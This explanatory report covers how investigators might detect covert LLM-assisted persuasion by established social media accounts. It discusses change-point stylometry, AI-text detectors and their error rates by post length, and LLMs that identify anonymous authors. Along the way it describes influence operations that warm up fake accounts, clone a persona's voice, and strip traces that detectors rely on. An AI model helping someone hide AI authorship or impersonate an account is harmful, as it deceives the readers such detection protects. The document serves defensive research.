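# Detecting Covert LLM-Assisted Persuasion by Established Online Accounts

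## What does covert LLM-assisted persuasion by an established account look like?

Covert LLM-assisted persuasion is advocacy that is written wholly or partly by a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and posted as one person's own words, hiding the LLM's help or the true author. It can come from a new account or an established one, meaning an account with a long public posting history under one identity. Established accounts are harder to judge because readers already trust them, and because an honest owner who takes up a new cause or new software can look much like a covert campaign from outside. Platforms, AI companies and independent researchers all try to tell honest owners from covert campaigns, each using different evidence.

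A hypothetical account, "Ruth," has a few thousand followers and has posted since 2018 about slug traps, tomato blight and parking disputes at the town council. Its spelling is inconsistent, and some weeks it posts nothing. Then, one Monday in spring, it stops posting about gardening and starts posting a polished 200-word argument every day for a cap on property taxes.

Several explanations are possible. Ruth may have started using an LLM, and may or may not disclose it in her profile. A campaign group may be paying her. She may have sold the account, or someone may have stolen her password. Ruth may never have existed, and the name and the garden may have been part of a persona (the identity an account presents, whether or not it matches whoever runs it) that somebody maintained until it became useful. Or Ruth's tax bill may have gone up, and she is writing more carefully as a result.

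*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Stivala, 2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 online marketplaces between February and June 2024, at a median price of $157. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) estimated that 0.25% of the YouTube accounts in one large index were repurposed, meaning they abruptly changed identity, in the first three months of 2025. An account whose buyer kept the previous owner's name and photograph would probably not be counted. A repurposed account may also never have been sold. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) includes accounts that were hijacked or always belonged to the same actor, as well as batches that one person creates and leaves idle to age before selling.

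### Text, author and deception

People who suspect Ruth tend to confuse three questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the author changed, and whether the account is deceiving readers about who is speaking or why. For example, someone pastes a post into a detector, gets the result "AI", and announces that Ruth is a fake.

In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) clarify the conflicting definitions used in research on detecting AI text. Most researchers in the field ask whether a human produced a given passage, while others ask whether it resembles a body of human writing. Dycke and colleagues propose a version of the second approach that compares the passage with one author's past work, which turns detection into a test of authorship. They also define a version that flags an AI-written sentence only if the prompt behind it violated an acceptable-use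 policy. The same text, produced the same way, can therefore pass under one definition and fail under another, and none of the definitions covers who paid for it.

With Ruth, every combination of answers is possible:

| Did an LLM write the text? | New author? | Are readers deceived? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ruth's tax bill doubled and she writes about it with care |
| No | No | Yes | Ruth writes every word, and hides that a lobby group pays her |
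| No | Yes | No | Ruth hands the account to her son, who announces it and writes his own posts |
| No | Yes | Yes | A buyer types the posts himself and signs them "Ruth" |
| Yes | No | No | Ruth's profile states that she drafts with ChatGPT |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ruth pastes in a lobby group's LLM text as her own opinion |
| Yes | Yes | No | A taxpayers' association openly takes over the account and labels its LLM drafts |
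| Yes | Yes | Yes | A buyer's software writes and posts every day in Ruth's name |

An account whose persona was false from the start belongs with the cases that have no new author. The same hidden operator wrote the old posts about, say, tomatoes and the new ones about taxes, so comparing them might reveal nothing suspicious.

OpenAI and Anthropic both define covert influence by deception, and neither definition mentions AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that hide the actors' "true identity or intentions". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also defines them by deceit, typically with the origin, sponsorship or coordination concealed.

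In a Russian case, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, but most of the articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website were copied. Of 36 articles linked to its supposed experts, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. An AI-text detector would presumably have correctly classified those copies as human-written and missed the fraud.

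### Degrees of help

"An LLM wrote it" can describe many kinds of AI use. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) offers a vocabulary for distinguishing them, though it is meant for academics who want to disclose their AI use, not for detecting covert use. One scale covers editing, from correcting spelling through repairing grammar and smoothing style to rearranging the whole argument. Another covers how the text was produced, from fully human writing through autocomplete, a short prompt, a detailed prompt and a long conversation to an automated pipeline. A separate scale records who was in control, from the human throughout to a largely autonomous system.

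Xexéo separates control over a post from the origin of its words because a person's control can vary even when an LLM writes all of them. Ruth might argue with a chatbot for an hour and reject four drafts before posting the fifth. She might also type "something against the tax bill" and post the result without reading it. An LLM wrote the words both times, but Ruth could defend only the first post if a neighbour asked her about it. With the least human control, a program chooses the day's angle, writes the post and publishes it while its owner is asleep.

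Milder help is common. Writing made up 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in a usage study that Harvard summarised, and about two-thirds of those messages involved editing, critiquing or summarising existing text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which sentence-level AI suggestions did not improve people's writing, while paragraph-level suggestions improved both quality and productivity but reduced the writers' sense of ownership. A sudden jump in polish like Ruth's is therefore weak evidence of help with whole paragraphs, since a careful human editor would produce the same jump.

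Any yes-or-no label has to cut this range somewhere, and Dycke and colleagues make the cut explicit. They label each word (strictly, each token, the unit in which an LLM handles text) as human, AI or mixed, and compute the AI share of a passage:

AI share = AI words ÷ all words

A passage counts as AI text if the share of its words supplied by an LLM reaches a chosen threshold, τ. If an LLM supplied 40 of the 100 words in one of Ruth's posts, the post is AI text at τ = 0.3 and human text at τ = 0.5. The formula does not count words that Ruth wrote and an LLM then corrected, which are labeled "mixed", so a post that an LLM polished from end to end can score zero.

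Deciding how much hidden help amounts to deceiving the reader takes judgement. Resnik and Hosseini, who write on research ethics and are cited by Xexéo, argue that the duty to disclose AI use should depend on whether it was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. By that standard, Ruth would not have to disclose spell-checking, but she would have to disclose pasting in AI text she hadn't read, because her followers take a daily argument as a sign that someone they know has thought about the tax.

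### Tools and their errors

Stylometry compares or identifies authors by their writing habits, such as sentence length and punctuation, so it is mainly useful for checking whether an account's author has changed. An AI-text detector estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Detecting deception about who is speaking or why requires other evidence, such as payments, login records or signs that several accounts work together.

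Both tools make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts, or honest accounts, that a tool wrongly flags. Detector builders often fix this rate in advance. For a version of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, the developers compared candidate models at a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one human-written text in 20,000. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts, or covert accounts, that a tool misses. For any given detector, lowering the false positive rate raises the false negative rate. The base rate is how common what the tool is looking for is in the population being examined, such as the 0.25% of YouTube accounts that changed identity. Without a base rate, nobody can work out how much a flag on Ruth proves.

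### Why the age of the account matters

An established account has an audience that already trusts it. The best evidence on this trust comes from video creators. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Some participants got creators who post mainly about politics, while others got creators who post mainly about things like food, fashion or humour and only occasionally discuss policy. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. The group assigned to those creators shifted its policy views about as much as the other group did, after seeing far fewer political videos, so each political video probably had much more influence.

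That is roughly Ruth's position on the Sunday before the tax posts begin. The experiment did not vary account age, though, and its apolitical creators stayed mostly apolitical. An account that drops gardening for a daily tax argument becomes a political creator and may lose the advantage within weeks. A patient operator would keep posting about gardening and bring up the tax cap only twice a month.

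Operators who lack an old account try to fake one. Anthropic removed a user who had built a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software ran "warm-up" routines to make each account look real before operators used it. In a different case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites with more than 250 commenting accounts, most of which dated from the same two months as the websites. Clustered creation dates help investigators, but an account that has been posting since 2018 would fall outside such a cluster.

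An account's age can also help investigators. Ruth's posts from 2018 to late 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they are almost certainly human writing, and investigators can compare them with her new posts, which they can't do with a new account. The comparison can show that the writing changed, but not that Ruth is a real person. Whoever controls the account also has the old posts and can have an LLM imitate them. Anthropic found something similar in an operation in the Central African Republic, whose operator exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels for "stylistic voice analysis" and cloning.

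### Do covert AI campaigns change opinions?

Nobody knows with much confidence what covert LLM-assisted persuasion by an established account looks like. Writing in October, DiResta (2026) accepted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but left open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. A year earlier, Jacob Shapiro, a professor who studies such operations, was more dismissive. In a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), he said their impact was often overstated and that he saw little evidence of major effects, or of LLMs amplifying propaganda.

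AI companies have mostly reported limited engagement or impact from influence operations. Anthropic's report covers nine operations, and most of the content its investigators found drew little or no authentic engagement. OpenAI judged the Burke Institute campaign's immediate impact limited. These reports are biased because a company can describe only the operations it caught, and Anthropic stopped several before they had built an audience. In Anthropic's cases, content had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it by radio, satellite and global television. The failed networks produced plenty of text but had hardly any readers, whereas an established account already has an audience.

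Experiments have measured how much LLMs persuade people, but in settings somewhat different from Ruth's. Apart from the University of Zurich's undisclosed test on Reddit, most pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic setting in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then had it covertly argue against some users' views on universal basic income for eight more weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

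Much of the gap arose because the stealth chatbot often failed to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added prompts to steer conversations towards economics, the topic never came up for 40% of the people assigned to that chatbot. Ruth doesn't have this problem, because she can post about the tax cap whenever she likes. But a post can't answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can, and people scroll past it. Her effect is probably nearer the small number, which Velez and colleagues compare to the effect of campaign advertisements. The creators whom Chmel and colleagues studied produced shifts of about 0.1 standard deviations, among viewers who were paid for paying attention.

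A campaign may also succeed without changing minds. In a Facebook field experiment, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), comments from a small, vocal minority affected how a much larger audience engaged with the posts. The comments came from real users and included no AI text. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University make this argument directly in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026). They tracked 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign seeded through social media influencers. Each story contained a telltale word, such as "Cartier", that hardly anyone had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

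Linvill thinks the campaign targets the conversation, which policymakers may then mistake for public opinion. A town councillor who has read Ruth's posts for eight years could make that mistake even if none of Ruth's followers changed their minds about the tax. The 8% figure is limited as evidence because it counts all messages that pair the two words, including those debunking the story.

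## Can a change in writing style show when an account began using an LLM?

If an account posts often enough, a sharp, lasting change in its writing style can show that something happened and roughly when, but not that the cause was an LLM. Only one method, from 2023, was built to find the post at which a timeline switches from a person's writing to a language model's, and its developers tested it only on timelines they had assembled themselves.

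### StyloCPA

In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who hijacks a credible Twitter account and uses a language model to post misinformation to its followers. A single tweet contains very little text for a detector to analyze, so their method, stylometric change point agreement (StyloCPA), looks for a change point, the position in a series of posts where their statistical properties shift.

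The method first turns each post into a row of numbers. Some describe the post's structure, such as the number of words, sentences and paragraphs and the average number of words per sentence. Others count punctuation marks, from commas to hashtags. Two more measure how varied the words are within a moving window and how readable the post is, using the Flesch Reading Ease score from 0 to 100. A timeline of 25 posts therefore gives a series of 25 numbers for each feature.

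StyloCPA then runs a change-point algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) on each series. If at least a share γ of the features show a change, the method flags a change of author and places it at the position where most of those features change. Kumarage and colleagues set γ at 0.15, which is a low threshold. Their list has about 13 features, or 23 if each punctuation mark counts separately, so changes in two to four of them are enough to flag a new author.

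PELT dates from 2012 and has nothing to do with language. It cuts a series of numbers into segments so as to minimise this total:

total = sum of the segments' costs + β × number of changes

The cost of a segment measures how badly one value summarises it. A common choice is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. Without the penalty β, putting each post in its own segment would always give the lowest total cost, zero. PELT makes a cut only if it lowers the total cost by at least β.

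PELT finds the minimum without trying every combination of cuts. It moves along the series and records, for each post t, the lowest total so far:

F(t) = the lowest value, over all earlier positions s, of F(s) + cost(posts s+1 to t) + β

Here s is the last post before the most recent cut, and F(0) = −β so that the first segment carries no penalty. If F(s) plus the cost of posts s+1 to t is at least F(t), a cut after s can't be the best last cut for t or any later post, so PELT drops s from the search.

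Suppose Ruth's last ten posts average 8, 12, 9, 11, 10, 18, 20, 19, 21 and 22 words per sentence. The mean of all ten is 15, and the squared deviations from it add up to 270. Splitting the series after the fifth post gives two halves with means of 10 and 20. The squared deviations within each half add up to 10, for a total of 20. The split reduces the sum by 250, so PELT detects a change if β is below 250.

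A common rule of thumb sets β at twice the variance of the noise, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of posts. The variance around the two means is about 2.5, which gives a β of roughly 11.5:

| Segments | Best place to cut | Squared deviations | Total at β = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cut | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | After post 5 | 20 | 31.5 |
| 3 | After posts 5 and 8 | 12.5 | 35.5 |

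PELT therefore splits the posts into two segments. With β below 7.5, it would also split the new posts after the eighth. With β below 5, it would find a change among Ruth's first five posts by treating the 8 as its own segment, although nothing had happened to her or her account. The choice of β therefore determines how often PELT flags an honest account. A detected change also doesn't show that Ruth used an LLM, because the numbers would be the same if she had opened her tax bill before the sixth post and started writing longer, angrier sentences.

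### The 2023 test

Kumarage and colleagues built 250 timelines of 25 tweets. Each began with human tweets about vaccines, climate change or Covid-19 and switched once, at a varying position, to tweets from a language model. The models were three sizes of GPT-2 and a similar open model, GPT-Neo, all trained further on human tweets so that their output matched in style and topic.

StyloCPA found the exact position of the switch in 82.2% of timelines and came within two posts of it in 89.2%. A random guess among 24 possible positions would be right about 4% of the time, so writing style did help locate the switch. However, StyloCPA was only slightly better than the alternatives. Running the same change-point step on the output of a trained detector, which scored each tweet as human or machine, gave 79.5% and 88.9%.

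It is unclear how well this result applies to an account like Ruth's, because the test included no real account that had switched from human to machine writing. When one user had too few tweets to fill the human part of a timeline, Kumarage and colleagues filled it with tweets from several users. That probably made the human parts noisier and the task harder, but it also means the method often had no single person's habits to learn and was instead distinguishing a group of people from a model. Each timeline also switched completely from human-written to machine-written tweets, so the test didn't cover people who use a model only to fix their grammar or only for some of their tweets.

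The topic also stayed the same within each timeline. Kumarage and colleagues report that a change of topic made no significant difference, but they compared timelines about different subjects, so their result doesn't cover a writer who switches from tomato blight to property taxes halfway through a timeline.

The most serious gap is that Kumarage and colleagues give no false positive rate for timelines in which nothing changed. They do report how accurately StyloCPA detected mixed timelines, and it did best of all the methods when it had only 50 training examples. They chose γ = 0.15 because it gave the best accuracy in locating the switch, but every timeline used to measure that accuracy contained a switch, so a method that declared a change on every account would not score any worse.

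Such a rate would be fairly easy to estimate by running the method on thousands of real accounts, using only posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost every change it flagged would be a false alarm for LLM use.

Later descriptions have overstated what StyloCPA can do. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes it as using LLMs to find sudden shifts in entropy, perplexity or syntax that indicate an account "has been sold or automated". StyloCPA instead counts words and punctuation, and its developers never tested it on a sold account.

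The switch from a person to a current chatbot could well be easier to see than the switch to GPT-2, because chatbots have strong habits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who revised an essay changed its mix of words by about 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), while LLM revisions averaged 0.476. The LLMs also used fewer pronouns and more nouns and adjectives. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) separated human from LLM text quite well using only typography, such as dashes, bold markers and blank lines. An updated StyloCPA could track all of these features. But Zhang and colleagues warn that anyone can remove the typographic traces with a simple clean-up, and that people sometimes produce them too. For example, a new phone that turns straight quotation marks into curly ones would create a permanent change point without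 any LLM use.

### Partial and occasional help

Research since 2023 has mostly moved from timelines to single documents in which human and LLM passages alternate. The mathematics carries over if one reads "post" for "sentence". Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, give every sentence a score from an existing AI-text detector and then look for shifts in the scores. For each possible cut they compute

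√(n₁ × n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)) × |mean₁ − mean₂|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences on either side. For Ruth's ten posts, cut in the middle, this is √2.5 × 10, or about 15.8. Its square is 250, exactly the saving that PELT found.

They improve the search by weighting each score by its reliability. A detector's score for a six-word sentence is mostly noise, and in an unweighted search one very noisy sentence can spoil the error guarantee for the whole document. Weighting by length or estimated variance largely fixes this. On an account's timeline, it would stop Ruth's "Thanks, Margaret!" from counting as much as a 200-word argument.

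Li and colleagues also prove when the search will succeed. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the condition is

(gap between average human and LLM scores)² × shortest stretch ≥ variance of the noise

The number of posts an investigator needs to find the switch with a given confidence is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two styles. If Ruth keeps half of her own style because the LLM only polishes her drafts, the gap halves and the investigator needs four times as many posts. If 10 posts were enough for wholesale replacement, polishing would take 40. The length of the shortest stretch between switches also matters. If an account alternates between the owner's posts and the LLM's every day or two, the method has almost nothing to average over. Li and colleagues show that no method can do much better than their weighted one at placing the boundaries, so this limit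 seems to come from the data rather than the algorithm.

After a cut, the procedure sorts the segments into two groups and labels the group with the higher average score as LLM-written. That makes sense for a document known to mix human and LLM writing. But on an account like Ruth's, any cut would lead the procedure to label some of her posts as LLM-written, even if the cut came from her writing more carefully.

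Because false cuts are common, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) designed a follow-up method, described in *LA-CPD*, to address them. Scores can swing widely between neighbouring sentences by the same writer because the content differs, so the method favours a cut only if the difference lasts across several sentences on both sides, and it penalizes each additional segment. On test documents that mixed human text with text from GPT-5.5, it labelled 79.6% of sentences correctly, against 74.7% for a version of the weighted method. It made these errors even though the researchers knew that the writers were one person and one model.

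### Asking an LLM to find the change

An investigator can ask an LLM where the author changes, without measuring stylistic features. *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sequences of sentences from Reddit threads. For each pair of consecutive sentences, the model had to predict whether the author changed. The predictions were scored with macro F1, which penalizes both missed changes and false ones. A perfect answer scores 1, and guessing three changes at random scores about 0.49.

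Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no training for the task, scored 0.86 on the easy set, 0.82 on the medium set and 0.66 on the hard one. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task beat it on all three, though only narrowly on the medium set. In the easy set, the sentences on either side of a predicted change tended to differ in meaning as well as style. In the hard set, authors often changed between sentences with similar content. Some of the success on easy problems therefore probably came from detecting a change of subject, which would be the wrong signal to rely on in Ruth's case.

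Claude's most common error was predicting too many changes. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to assume about three authors. That was a sensible guess for these threads, most of which have two to four, but an investigator looking at Ruth's account needs a tool that can report a single author. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025 and newer models would probably do better, though I know of no reason why a leading prompt wouldn't bias them too.

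### Naming the writer

In 2026 several journalists found that an LLM could go further and name them from samples of their writing. For The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, 125 words of an unpublished column, and it named her. It also named her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Megan McArdle needed 1,441 words of an old romance novel and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel to get the same result, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers was also identified from part of his 2019 book, although a model may have memorized a published book.

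These results come from famous columnists testing themselves, and such tests are easy to contaminate. One of Piper's readers kept getting wrong names because the model was picking writers from a list in the reader's own settings. The model did not identify Piper's friends who publish little, but it sometimes named a mutual friend instead. An investigator who ran Ruth's posts through it might wrongly accuse another member of her gardening club.

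Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran the experiment at scale, without giving the model web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished anonymous peer reviews from a machine-learning conference. It gave the right username for 31% of new Reddit comments. That figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 13% for those with 1 to 50. The model's rating of its familiarity with a username predicted its success better than the user's activity did.

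That study did not follow any account through a switch to an LLM, but an investigator could adapt its method by giving the model Ruth's posts one at a time, in order, and seeing whether it stops identifying her as the author. How much ten misses in a row would mean depends on how often the model normally recognises her posts. If it recognises 69% of them, ten straight misses would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times, treating the posts as independent. At 13%, which is closer to the rate for most accounts, they would happen about one time in four.

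Even a clear drop would be ambiguous. Desai and colleagues found that the models' explanations relied on content as well as style, so the model might stop recognising Ruth only because she stopped mentioning slugs. A real change might also cause no drop. Claude Opus 5.5 named 16.8% of the writers of a set of Reddit comments, and still named 10.4% after another LLM had rewritten the comments to hide the writers' style, so light LLM polishing could leave Ruth recognisable. A model whose training data includes posts from after the switch may also have learned the new operator's style as Ruth's.

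One striking passage is not enough to show that a writer used an LLM. In *Stylometric Summer?*, the blogger anotherpanacea tested a prize-winning short story that readers had accused of being AI-generated. Given the first 500 words, GPT-5 wrote the next 150, and its vocabulary overlapped with the real continuation more than in the same test on a story known to be machine-written. The overlap was substantially lower at three other points in the story, and the average of all four fell between the results for the known AI text and a known human one. Desai and colleagues note that the story's author went on to win the overall prize with no finding of misconduct.

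### Why an honest account's style changes

A change in text length can by itself produce a convincing break in a measure of writing style. In August 2026, Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had started to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users had not. Three months later, Liu retracted the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The similarity measure rose with comment length. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, and when they stopped shrinking, the measure showed an apparent break. The break disappeared when Liu compared only comments of similar length across all six million comments.

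Many of StyloCPA's features are lengths or counts. When Ruth moves from two-line remarks to 200-word arguments, her word count, sentence count and total punctuation all jump together, and that alone might be enough to pass the 15% threshold, even though these features largely measure the same change. Liu tested more than 2,000 alternative dates and found that the supposed effect at ChatGPT's launch was unremarkable among them. An investigator can run the same check on Ruth's account, and should doubt the result if many other dates also look like change points.

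Topic is harder to hold fixed, because an influence campaign usually brings a new topic with it. Desai and colleagues measured how much subject matter reveals about authorship. Given only five keywords for a research paper, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of its authors 12% of the time. The title and abstract raised this to 53%, and the full text to 76%. An investigator could compare Ruth's tax posts with her old posts about parking disputes, which are still complaints about the council, but there may be only a dozen parking posts.

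Writers also have more than one style at any given time. People write differently to a council officer than to a friend, and *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) models each author as a mixture of styles. Mood presumably matters too, though the model still identified McArdle from a romance novel she wrote while miserable after a breakup. It had over a thousand words to work from, while Ruth's readers see only a couple of hundred.

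Writing style drifts even without such a change. In the same study, a model of an author's early writing became much worse at recognising that author within 24 months, especially on Reddit. The authors had settled into new styles that were as consistent as their old ones. Ruth's pre-ChatGPT posts are therefore a weaker baseline, because she may no longer write that way by 2026. Her posts from the months just before the suspected switch are a better comparison, but she could already have been quietly using an LLM by then.

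An account's style can also change because everyone's vocabulary is changing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of LLMs became more common in real news text, while matched ordinary words did not. Journalists using LLMs could explain that. But *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports that the same kind of vocabulary is becoming more common in unscripted speech, though it is not certain whether LLMs caused the change or sped up an existing trend. A person who has never used an LLM can pick up words like "underscore" from colleagues and podcasts.

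The words that mark LLM-written prose change over time. "Delve", the best-known marker of ChatGPT's prose, peaked in scientific papers in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which attributes the fall to newer models and public awareness of the word. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction, cites earlier work in which the use of "significant" kept rising while the use of other markers fell. A word list from 2024 would probably miss an operator who began using an LLM in 2026, and might flag an honest writer who happens to favor the listed words.

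In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li followed 2,100 Discord users from before ChatGPT's release to after it. They measured how much better a modern language model could predict a text than a model trained only on pre-2022 writing could. By this and related measures, 18% of the users moved towards LLM-like prose, while 21% stayed as distinct from it or became more so. The largest group, 41%, changed their style only moderately while writing more about AI, and the rest fitted no pattern. These measures can't distinguish the users among the 18% who used an LLM from those who had merely absorbed its phrasing.

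They also ran PELT on averages for the whole population, and it placed a break in style in the second quarter of 2023. The shift then partly reversed, which they attributed to people avoiding phrases that had begun to sound like a machine. If Ruth's change point falls in spring 2023, many other people's writing changed around the same time. A change point on a particular Monday in 2026, when similar accounts show nothing unusual, is much harder to explain by drift.

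Making that comparison takes many posts, and most accounts don't have enough. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that less active political commenters wrote longer and more predictable comments after ChatGPT's release, and that the fall in unpredictability was five to ten times as large for them as for the most active 10%. The people whose writing seems to have changed most therefore have the fewest posts to compare. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), which tracked 44,936 authors, the median author had seven posts over 123 days, fewer than the ten in Ruth's example.

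## How well do detectors recognise machine-written text in short posts?

Most accounts post too little for investigators to detect a change point, so they often have to judge posts one at a time. On passages of a few hundred words, the best detectors wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 human texts. They make more mistakes on texts under 50 words, and their accuracy at that length has been measured on small samples. A detector can also miss most of what a new LLM writes until the detector is updated.

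### How detectors work

Some detectors need no examples of machine-written text. They use a language model to measure how predictable each word in a post is, given the words before it. After "The slugs have eaten my", for example, a model might give "lettuce" a probability of 0.3 and "wellingtons" almost none. LLMs mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to be predictable to another language model, while people more often choose words to which the model gives a low probability.

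Perplexity summarises this over a whole text:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A text's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gives its words. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. Low perplexity suggests a machine wrote the text, but a recipe or a legal notice is predictable whoever writes it, so newer methods compare the text with a baseline. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of the words the model would have picked in the same places. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under a second model.

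In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested both methods on scientific abstracts that LLMs had rewritten. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, both methods missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every LLM version.

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Nakajima and Mizuno paired each of 3,164 human-written abstracts with an LLM's rewrite of it, then trained a small language model called RoBERTa to label texts as human or AI. Both texts in a pair report the same research, so the classifier has to learn differences in wording rather than subject. It then scores each new text, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are also classifiers.

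The newest approach is to ask a leading LLM. Desai and colleagues, whose work on naming anonymous writers came up earlier, gave each model one document and a prompt asking separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model listed its evidence and estimated the AI share of each from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counted as AI. This barely worked in 2024, when GPT-4o labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was correct 94% of the time.

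### Why short posts are harder

One unlikely word can greatly increase the perplexity of a short text. In the four-word example, replacing a word that has a probability of 0.5 with one that has a probability of 0.001 raises perplexity from 2.8 to 13.4. In a 40-word text with the same mix of probabilities, the same substitution raises it only to 3.3.

More generally, when a detector averages evidence over words, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of words. Suppose LLM text scores 0.5 points higher per word than human text on average, and individual words vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the threshold is set so that 5% of human posts get flagged, and the averages follow a bell curve, the detector catches this many LLM posts:

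| Words in post | Noise in the average | Gap ÷ noise | LLM posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 88% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 4.0 | 99% |

These numbers are invented, and real detectors gain less from extra length than in this example because neighbouring words aren't independent. Some posts, such as "Thanks, Margaret!", are impossible to classify because a person and an LLM would write the same words.

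### Error rates by length

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and Amazon and restaurant reviews. Four LLMs (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set on the same topics and at similar lengths. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and a free detector trained on the output of GPT-2.

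The table gives the results for the two commercial detectors that scored every passage. The misses are shown as ranges because they vary with the LLM that wrote the text.

| Passages | Average human length | Pangram wrongly flags | GPTZero wrongly flags | Pangram misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0–3.2% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% |
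| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% |
| Blog posts | under 50 words | 0% | 1.7% | 0–3.4% | 0–13.8% |
| Amazon reviews | under 50 words | 1.9% | 3.0% | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | under 50 words | 2.5% | 3.3% | 0–6.7% | 6.7–20.0% |

Ruth's daily 200-word arguments are about as long as the blog posts, on which Pangram made almost no mistakes. Her old two-line remarks match the bottom rows of the table. OriginalityAI isn't in the table because it returned a length error for some of the shortest passages. The free detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

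These results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy somewhat. For the longer passages, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each genre using the same passages they then scored. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and somebody checking Ruth's posts has no labelled collection to choose a threshold with. But with a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram flagged no human-written passages and missed only 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, although long novel excerpts dominate that average.

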